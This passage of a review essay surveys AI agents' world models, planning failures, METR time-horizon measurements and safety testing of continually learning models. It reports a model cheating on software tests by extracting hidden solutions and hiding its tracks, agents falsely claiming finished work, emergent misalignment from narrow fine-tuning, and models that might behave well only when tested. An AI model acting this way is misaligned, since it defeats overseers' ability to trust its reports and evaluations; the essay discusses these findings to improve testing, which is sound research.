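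The same gap appears when a model has to act for itself. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (Akata et al., 2025), GPT-4 played a game in which two players do best by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. Taking turns is a sensible compromise. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, although it could predict the partner's next move when asked. It coordinated better when it had to predict that move before choosing. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for LLMs* (Riemer et al., 2025) also found that open models which could predict a partner's behaviour often failed to adapt to it, even when the partner followed a very simple rule.

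Training for reasoning doesn't reliably close this gap. Decrypto is a word game in which a player has to give hints that a teammate will understand and an eavesdropper won't. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu et al., 2025) builds versions of classic psychology experiments into the game and reports that the leading reasoning models did worse on them than older models. In another example, from Continual Learning Bench, keeping notes on poker opponents with fixed habits lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's winnings.

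Winning doesn't prove that a model understands its opponent, either. Moore and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), using a game in which a player has to persuade someone to choose a particular policy by revealing the right facts. The player is either told what the target knows and wants or has to ask. The first targets were simple programs that responded only to relevant information. Against them, language models did very well when told what the target knew and wanted, but worse than chance when they had to ask. Against human targets, the models beat human persuaders in both conditions. Moore and colleagues suggest that the models won through rhetoric, which works on people but not on the programs.

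An agent may also be able to negotiate well without theory of mind. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents and found that warm agents got better results, but an agent can be warm to everyone without working out what anyone in particular wants. A test of theory of mind should therefore change what the other side knows or wants and check whether the agent's offer changes to match.

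Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, so the experiments' results may not describe the latest models.

### Does a world model need its own architecture?

For the world model in his 2022 proposal, LeCun recommends a type of network called the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A video model that predicts every pixel wastes effort on details nobody can predict, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. If a pixel is equally likely to be leaf or sky, the guess with the smallest squared error is a blur halfway between the two. A JEPA avoids this by predicting an abstract summary of the next scene. Its loss is

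*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

Here *x* is the present scene, *y* is a later one and *a* is the action taken between them. The encoder *E* turns a scene into a list of numbers, and the predictor *P* estimates what that list will be after the action. The encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the approaching car.

*E* could also leave out everything by giving the same numbers for every scene. The prediction would then always be right and the loss would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPAs goes into preventing it. One common remedy is to calculate *E*(*y*) with a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

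Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best-known test of the idea on robots. Assran and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of video, then added less than 62 hours of robot recordings so that it could predict the effects of actions. To move a cup, the robot gets a picture of the desired result and follows LeCun's planning loop, choosing actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the picture. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the robot picked up and placed objects in about 65% to 80% of attempts. That is impressive for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and the system was sensitive to the camera's position.

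JEPAs have also done well at intuitive physics, though only on some tests. In a 2025 study by Garrido and colleagues, an earlier version was 98% accurate at telling possible videos from impossible ones, such as videos where an object vanishes behind a screen. Models that predicted pixels or reasoned in text did little better than guessing. On IntPhys 2, a harder test that Meta released the same year, most models were near chance, while people were almost perfect.

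The opposing view is that next-token training followed by reinforcement learning produces world models without any special design. To predict text well, a model needs to represent what the text is about, and reinforcement learning then penalises it when a wrong picture leads to a bad action. Othello-GPT supports the claim about prediction. ARC-AGI-3 supports the conclusion more strongly, because language models now build working models of its unfamiliar games as they play.

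But those games consist of coloured cells that change by fixed rules, so a model can describe them completely in symbols. LeCun's objection was about video and the physical world, so success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't refute it. V-JEPA 2's success doesn't prove him right either, since it isn't evidence that other architectures must fail.

The choice between language models and LeCun's approach may also be less stark than the debate suggests. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers*, the study of deeper taxi models, trained an ordinary transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which applies LeCun's main idea within a language model.

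### How far weak mental modelling is built in

Transformers aren't inherently weak at mentally modelling worlds they can describe in symbols. A plain transformer learned the Othello board from lists of moves, and today's best models can learn a new game about as efficiently as people. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much it can track in one pass, but notes and written reasoning get around much of this limit. It is still unclear whether the design makes transformers weak at modelling the physical world.

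The effect of scale is harder to judge. Making the taxi model deeper helped, but making it wider didn't. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose across successive models that differed in training as well as size, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Different training helps. The taxi model learned the city better from random walks than from short routes, and a reasoning model predicted behaviour much better than GPT-4o did. The Decrypto results suggest that these gains may not carry over to every task that involves other minds.

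Scaffolds help a great deal. Preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%, and a reminder nearly doubled GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting what people would do. Both models already had most of what they needed but weren't using it.

Weak mental modelling is therefore not a design-level limit in closed, rule-governed settings. Nobody has shown that it is one in physical settings or in dealings with people, but there is much less evidence that training will remove it there. An early AGI could plausibly be excellent at software and unreliable at judging what a customer has misunderstood. To look for such a gap, a tester can change one fact that ought to matter, such as whether a street is closed or a bag is transparent, and check whether the system's action changes too.

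## How each weakness damages planning

A robot that avoids a closed street has predicted that its usual route would fail and chosen another. Longer plans repeat this process many times. At each turn, the planner:

1. predicts what each possible action would do
2. estimates whether it can carry the action out
3. chooses an action
4. acts
5. compares the result with the prediction
6. revises the plan, and its picture of the world if that was wrong.

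Suppose a dental practice gives an agent three months to organise its move to a new building.

Weak mental modelling damages the agent's predictions. The agent books the X-ray installers to arrive before the electricians finish, so the installers find no power supply. It writes to tell all the patients that the practice "is relocating in June", but doesn't foresee that people with appointments on moving day will go to the old address. A tester would see the agent fail to foresee consequences and misread people.

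Poor self-modelling makes the agent overestimate some of its abilities and underestimate others when it plans. The agent agrees to arrange the phone contract, although the company only takes orders by phone and the agent can't make calls. It pays a designer for a floor plan it could have drawn itself. Poor self-modelling also makes the agent worse at comparing its progress with the plan. If it records the broadband as ordered when it has only filled in half the form, its records match the plan and nothing looks wrong until moving day.

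Forgetting makes it harder for an agent to revise its plans, because the agent can lose what it learned from an earlier change. In week two, the landlord mentions that the lift is out of service on Tuesdays, so the agent moves a furniture delivery to Wednesday. By week six, it has forgotten about the lift and books the carpet fitters for a Tuesday. The tester sees a repeated mistake whether the agent lost the information from its weights or from its notes.

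A symptom can have more than one cause. The agent may have lost the message about the lift, or it may still have it but not realise that carpet fitters need a lift. The tester can check by restarting the agent just before the booking, with the landlord's message at the top of its context window. If the agent still chooses Tuesday, memory isn't the main problem. The tester can then give it a correct forecast instead, or an accurate list of what it can and can't do, and see which changes the decision.

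### How errors add up

Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 97% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the job. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the job 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). If it catches and repairs half its errors, the success rate rises to 98.5% for each step and 74% for the whole job.

To repair even half its errors, an agent has to be good at noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause and carrying out a repair. If it manages each of these 80% of the time, it repairs 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of its errors. Now suppose a poor self-model often leads it to believe it has finished a step when it hasn't, so that it notices only 40% of its errors. It then repairs 26% of them, and its success rate on the job drops by 10 percentage points to 64%, even though it makes no more mistakes than before.

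One weakness can also keep the agent from noticing or correcting another. If the agent expects a phone engineer within two days and the wait is ten, it could learn to allow more time. But it won't learn this if it has already marked the phone line as finished, and the lesson won't help with the next move if nobody saves it.

*Real AGI*, an online essay, makes the corresponding argument about strengths. An agent that can learn can save the results of slow reasoning and use the strategies it has learned to reason more efficiently later. The numbers above support the general point, since doubling the share of errors an agent notices also doubles the share it repairs, even if its other skills don't improve. The essay expects developers to add the missing abilities to language models fairly easily. In a reply to a sceptical reader, its author admits that two earlier projects to connect such components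 were a nightmare, but argues that the general intelligence of language models makes the job easier.

One strength can make up for a different weakness. A coding agent that predicts badly can run the program and check the result, which works well when mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. If a job can be repeated and someone can tell whether it worked, two independent attempts, each with a 54% chance of success, give a 79% chance that at least one succeeds. The dental practice can rehearse the transfer of its patient records on a copy, but it can't rehearse moving the X-ray machine. For that move, the agent needs either good foresight or enough self-knowledge to ask an electrician before booking anything.

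### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well agents handle long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit organisation. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, tested models on the same tasks, and estimated how a model's chance of success depends on the time a person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

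METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A tester also can't create a long task by adding up short ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task uses the whole planning loop. It is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

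METR fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the human time, which is equivalent to

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For comparison, if an agent were equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, its chance of success *P* would halve with every additional *h* of task length, so *P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*) for a task of length *t*. *P* is 0.8 when *t* = 0.32*h*, so the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be 32% as long as those it completed half the time.

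### Why 27 minutes and nearly five hours can both be right

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was about 9% of the 50% horizon. With a constant failure rate, it would have been 93 minutes. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, about 18% as long, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025).

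The ratio of Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is evidence against the idea that its plans break down on long tasks. If they did, its failure rate would rise as the work went on, and the ratio would be above 32%. Instead, its success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. The two published horizons give a *k* of about 0.58 and a success rate of about 33% on 16-hour tasks, compared with 10% under a constant failure rate. The 80% horizon is low because the model fails more short tasks than a constant rate would predict.

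Differences between tasks probably explain much of this. METR gave GPT-5 several attempts at each task that takes a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its success therefore depended heavily on the task, even among tasks of similar length.

A mixture like this lowers the ratio even if the agent never loses track of its task. Suppose the agent's chance of success halves with each additional hour of task length for one kind of task, and with each additional 16 hours for another. If half the tasks are of each kind, the agent completes 80% of 40-minute tasks and 50% of three-hour tasks. The ratio of those two lengths is 22%, even though the failure rate is constant within each kind.

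The fitting method also contributes. METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. If a new model solves more of the hardest tasks, the curve gets flatter, and its 80% point can move to shorter tasks even if the model does no worse on those. The result also depends on only a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which developers deliberately train their models.

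So the 9% is good evidence that Opus 4.5 was unreliable on some fairly short tasks, but little evidence about its planning. An agent could plan worse as each task goes on and still produce a flat curve, if the tasks differed enough in how well they suited it. A direct test of planning would have to vary the length of a task while keeping the kind of work the same.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the long-term growth in time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Adapting to mistakes belongs to the last two stages of the loop, and developers evidently improved it without replacing the basic design.

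### METR's latest figures

By early 2026, models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR then warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, since only five of its 228 tasks were that long.

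GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by exploiting bugs in the test environment, extracting hidden solutions and trying to cover its tracks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted these runs, and that METR didn't consider any of the values reliable. None of the three weaknesses explains the cheating, since to find a hidden solution and hide that it did so, an agent has to predict fairly well what will get it a pass. The model may have planned well in pursuit of the wrong goal.

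*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated METR's results with a new set that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Finishing week-long tasks is strong evidence that language models can sustain a plan, at least when software can check the result.

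Models did much worse on new tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A useful evaluation has to work when researchers run it and tell them something they want to know. An AI could design a poor one because it misreads the researchers, poorly understands how the tested models behave, or can't judge its own ideas. We can't tell from the scores which of these is the cause. The scores are consistent with a limit of training, since reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good.

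### How agents do on real research work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and don't depend on earlier conversations. The people it timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster. AI companies' internal records avoid some of these problems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks on their own:

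| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The tasks in the lower row are about twice as long. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21%. The agents succeeded at 35% of them. In March they succeeded at 13%, compared with the 5% that squaring would give. As in METR's tests, success fell more slowly with length than it would at a constant failure rate. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

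TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports that the agents struggle to plan experiments, and that finished-looking work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. These hidden mistakes could come from poor self-modelling, like the false claims of complete file reviews that Smyth and colleagues counted. But an agent might also report honestly on work whose faults it can't see, and success rates don't distinguish these two cases.

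OpenAI's earlier report, from September, found that its researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This is weak evidence that the agents plan badly, because the researchers may prefer to choose their own direction.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such records show how misleading METR's chart is. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

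Part of this gap comes from how METR measured the human times. Naam notes that a field expert may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If the full factor of ten applied, the chart would be too high by a factor of three or four. Messier work could account for much of the rest, since METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. An 80% horizon also comes out short when an agent's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, as Opus 4.5's 27 minutes showed. Naam is right that METR's figures shouldn't be read as how long a real job an agent can do unaided, but his figures don't show that agents fail because they lose track of long plans.

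### Research with no fixed answer

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1%, most of it spent on ideas that fail.

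GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also seemed to have made progress, but careful checks showed that their gains were random noise. The agents had not compared their results properly. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries enough changes will sometimes get a faster run by luck. An agent with a good model of its experiment would repeat the run before believing the result. It is unclear whether these agents didn't expect the noise or knew about it and didn't check.

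Suppose an agent runs every experiment for a research paper correctly, but experts reject the paper's conclusions. Forgetting is unlikely to be the cause, because the technical work is sound. The agent may have misjudged which findings would matter, or failed to see the flaws in its own argument. A tester can present the paper to the agent as somebody else's work and ask for a review. If the agent then finds the flaws, it was able to recognize them but didn't check its own argument.

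The 2026 port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to the programming language Rust shows that agents can complete a large project, but this project suited them unusually well. The existing program defines what the new one should do, so an agent can compare the two piece by piece and doesn't have to decide what is worth building. A weak world model does little harm when every wrong prediction quickly leads to a failed test.

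### Running a business, playing a long game

*New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* argues that today's language models fall "comically short" of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. On this view, models can do pieces of the work but need people to keep assigning those pieces and to keep the project on track. The example helps show how much planning a person does without noticing, but it isn't an experiment, and very few people could pass the same test. It also doesn't identify which ability is missing, since a founder needs lasting memory, self-knowledge and an understanding of customers all at once.

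Simulated businesses let researchers examine the failures one at a time. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine for months of simulated time. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and stock, but some of its runs collapsed. In one, it assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, then couldn't restock the machine. It decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

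The trouble began with a wrong belief about the world, which checking the inventory would have corrected. Every later step made sense only if that belief was true. The researchers found no clear link between when collapses happened and when the context window filled up, so forgetting probably wasn't the main cause.

Long video games show how memory can preserve an error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in 2025, after about 813 hours in its first complete run. It spent many hours looking for a cup of tea to give to a guard, because players need the tea in a later remake, though it doesn't exist in the original game. Google also reported that false statements sometimes got into the model's goals and summaries, and that it could then take a very long time to give up an impossible goal. Better memory alone would not have helped, since the notes already kept exactly what the model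 had written.

These results are from 2025. Newer models do better in unfamiliar games and may also be better with physical objects. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) describes a set of robot tasks that took people 181 minutes with a model's help. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, did all but one of them in under ten minutes. It couldn't put a ball back where it had been before the robot hit it. People had struggled with this as well, so the cause may have been poor prediction of how the ball would roll or a clumsy robot.

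### Misreading the person who set the task

A plan can succeed at every step and still do the wrong thing if the planner misunderstands what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants, and often expands a task beyond the request. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

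It looks like weak theory of mind, but he also thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward. A model can understand a user well and still work for an imagined grader. A tester can check this by asking the model, before it starts, what the user wants and what would annoy them. If the answer is wrong, the model has misread the user. If it's right but the model then does something else, better theory of mind won't fix the problem.

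## Whether safety tests still hold for a system that keeps learning

A tester who asks a model what its user wants learns about the model as it is that day. The answer is useful to the owner only if the system still behaves the same way a month later.

### What freezing gives a tester

Safety test results mostly still apply to a frozen model after deployment, because the model people use is the one that passed the tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. If a user reports a dangerous answer, the developer can investigate it on the same weights that produced it.

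An agent's notes and context can change its behaviour even when its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B before and after it built up a memory of past work. The agent's refusal rate for harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the success rate of attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. One explanation is that agents repeat whatever was associated with past success. For example, a shop's agent whose notes show that refunds led to the best ratings may start giving refunds to people who aren't owed them.

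*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the whole configuration that will be deployed, including its memory, tool rules and workflows. Testing an agent with an empty memory provides little evidence about how it will behave after six months of work.

### Versions, retests and approval

Once a system's weights change during use, its test report describes a version that is no longer running. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls this "loss of certification" and treats it as a bigger drawback of continual learning than computing time, because benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all apply to one exact set of weights. If each customer's copy learns separately, a thousand customers would soon have a thousand different untested models.

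*RADE* (2026) offers a simple way to find out what an update changed:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *x* is a request and *g*ₜ(*x*) is what version *t* does with it, such as answer, abstain or pass it to a person. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 stored requests through both versions and 30 get a different outcome, so *D* is 3%. The new version refuses 20 harmful requests that the old one answered, but answers 10 that the old one refused. It refuses more harmful requests overall, but the tester still has ten new failures to investigate. *D* doesn't change when an answer gets worse but is still an answer, so the tester also has to grade the content of the answers. *RADE* recommends using fresh requests alongside the stored ones, which also helps if the system has adapted to the stored requests.

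Running every test after every update would be expensive. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) suggests running lightweight checks as often as the model trains. A developer could run the full set of tests only on a regular schedule and after any update where a lightweight check finds a change.

Someone also has to decide whether users get the new version. *Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (2026) describes an automatic gate between training and release. It compares the old and new versions on a stored set of situations, checks that the new one is useful, and signs a record of the result. It switches users over only if the new version passes both checks. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe to use, should state who can approve a version and who can reverse an update. Naming these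 people matters most when many robots share one set of weights, because a bad update gives them all the same fault.

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites principles that American, Canadian and British regulators issued in 2023 for "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it will make to a device and how it will test them. Such plans are more suitable for a scanner that learns to recognise one disease than for an AGI, because nobody can list everything an AGI might learn. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* proposes letting a system learn in a sandbox before release to see how its behaviour could develop, then continuing to forecast its behaviour after release.

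These precautions slow improvement. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests strict checks for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read.

### Is a frozen model safer?

*Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that a fixed system isn't safer than one that keeps learning, because the world changes around it. A fraud detector frozen in January may miss a scam invented in March. However, the developer could train a new version in April, test it and freeze it again. The argument for learning during use is therefore strongest where waiting for the next release would be dangerous.

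Forgetting may indirectly help safety by giving developers a reason to freeze their models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) says forgetting is why today's language models are largely static, and warns that progress in continual learning could undermine rules that apply to a particular model. But forgetting can also undo safety training, so preventing it might make each update safer while encouraging developers to make many more updates.

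### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, published at the ICLR conference in 2024, showed that a developer can damage safety training without meaning to. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary sets of instructions and answers, going through each set once. Before and after, they gave the models 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. These are the shares of replies with the worst rating:

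| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (with images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Qi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be helpful made them less willing to refuse. Mixing 250 safety examples into the data, a form of replay, lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but using 1,000 gave 22.1%.

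A series of harmless updates can damage a model's safety much more than a single one. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. Its safety score, which combines refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias, fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6. After further training on finance and science, it was 24.9.

Their remedy identifies the directions of weight change that most affect safe behaviour, then removes most of the movement in those directions from each update, much as orthogonal gradient descent protects old tasks. If refusals still fall more than 5% below their original rate, the system retrains briefly on safety examples. With this method, the score was 85.2 after three updates and 81.6 after five. After three updates, performance on the new subjects was only 1.3 points lower than with ordinary training.

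Even with the remedy, the model lost 9.8 points over five updates, though never more than 2.7 in a single update. A check that compared each version only with the previous one, and allowed a drop of 3 points, would have passed all five. Testers should therefore also compare each version with the original, as Guo and colleagues do for refusals.

Developers may also be able to leave out the most damaging training examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that examples with large gradients did the most harm and pushed models back towards their pre-trained behaviour. Filtering out these examples preserved more of the safety training, and the models still learned their new tasks competitively.

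### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can have much broader effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked to illustrate the effect, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen beforehand.

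In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found the effect well beyond code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also produced broad misalignment.

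Wang and colleagues think that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including immoral ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the immoral ones because they make those answers more likely. In GPT-4o's activations, they found a "toxic persona" feature that could cause misalignment when strengthened and suppress it when weakened. The feature's activation rose noticeably when just 5% of the training data was bad, while the standard questions still showed no misalignment, so it could give testers an early warning.

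Some models are more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run.

The models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. Stopping at the last checkpoint with no significant misalignment preserved 93% of the new skill on average. But that checkpoint varied even between runs of the same model. It came at step 24 in one of Qwen3-235B's runs and step 12 in the other, so developers have to keep testing during training. They also can't rely on stopping early if the system is meant to learn indefinitely.

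The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026) has a similar weakness. It reduces the misalignment by up to 95% by discouraging training from strengthening the internal features behind it. But the misalignment returns under prolonged training, possibly through other features.

### When a remedy hides the problem

Wang and colleagues found that training a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for just 35 steps reduced its rate of malicious answers to 0.1%. However, some misalignment may remain that the standard test questions miss.

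In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour could still be misaligned in such contexts.

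In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on a mix of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Testers therefore need to know what a system has learned from and write some tests that resemble that material. For a system that learns in use, this means keeping a record of its experience.

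*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a model almost at once, but the cure depended largely on the length of the answers. When the answers were the same length, models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This is a reason to doubt quick cures as well as some of the more alarming results.

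Two other approaches look promising, though neither is proven for long-term learning:

- *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small group of directions from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when the researchers removed random directions instead.
- In inoculation prompting, which researchers introduced in 2025, the training prompt tells the model that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable in that exercise. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that this greatly reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Training on documents that taught the model the same idea did not prevent the misalignment, although the model adopted the belief.

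Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still become misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation text. The effect was weaker when the models trained on their own answers.

### Does better self-knowledge make a system safer?

A model that can't observe its own dispositions can't report them reliably, even if it is honest. If an update makes it more willing to deceive, it may still describe itself as truthful because its training text describes AI assistants that way. A better self-model could let it report such changes, including ones the tester hadn't thought to look for.

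There is some evidence that a model's self-knowledge can update as training changes its behaviour. After Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour more often than the old, though they were still usually wrong. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models rewarded for giving bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

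The case against better self-knowledge is that it could help a system recognise when it is being tested. If the system then behaved well only during tests, good results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) lists introspection among the abilities that make an agent useful but also capable of deceiving people.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this problem by making tests as much like real use as possible. Developers predict how often a model will misbehave, then measure the actual rate in the same way after release. A large gap between the two rates would show that the tests were misleading, but not whether the model had recognised them as tests.

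Keeping a model's self-knowledge poor would do little to protect safety tests. A model can learn what tests look like from ordinary text even if it cannot observe its own dispositions. A system can also pass standard tests and misbehave elsewhere without recognising that it is being tested, as the fish-recipe model shows. Better self-reports therefore seem worth having, provided that testers treat them as grounds for investigation and never accept a model's assurance of safety in place of a test.

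### Does weak planning make a system safer?

A harmful plan with many steps gives a poor planner many chances to fail. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, the plan succeeds 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. An early failure may also alert people while the damage is still small.

But the poor planner would make the same mistakes in ordinary work. Across a million harmless 20-step jobs, it would make at least one mistake in about 880,000, compared with about 180,000 for the better planner. If one in 10,000 of those flawed jobs injured someone, the poor planner would cause about 88 injuries and the better one about 18. Minai makes a similar point about a robot waiter or care-home attendant, which would keep making bad choices if it couldn't revise its plans.

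Which effect matters more depends on how often agents attempt harmful plans and how much damage a successful one would do, since a single catastrophe could outweigh many accidents. There is little direct evidence on either, but there are reasons not to rely on weak planning for protection. In ten independent attempts at the plan with a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 73%, so early failures help only if someone notices and intervenes. Agents that falsely report finished work make failures harder to notice. Recent models can also complete week-long software tasks, so any protection from weak planning is already shrinking in software.

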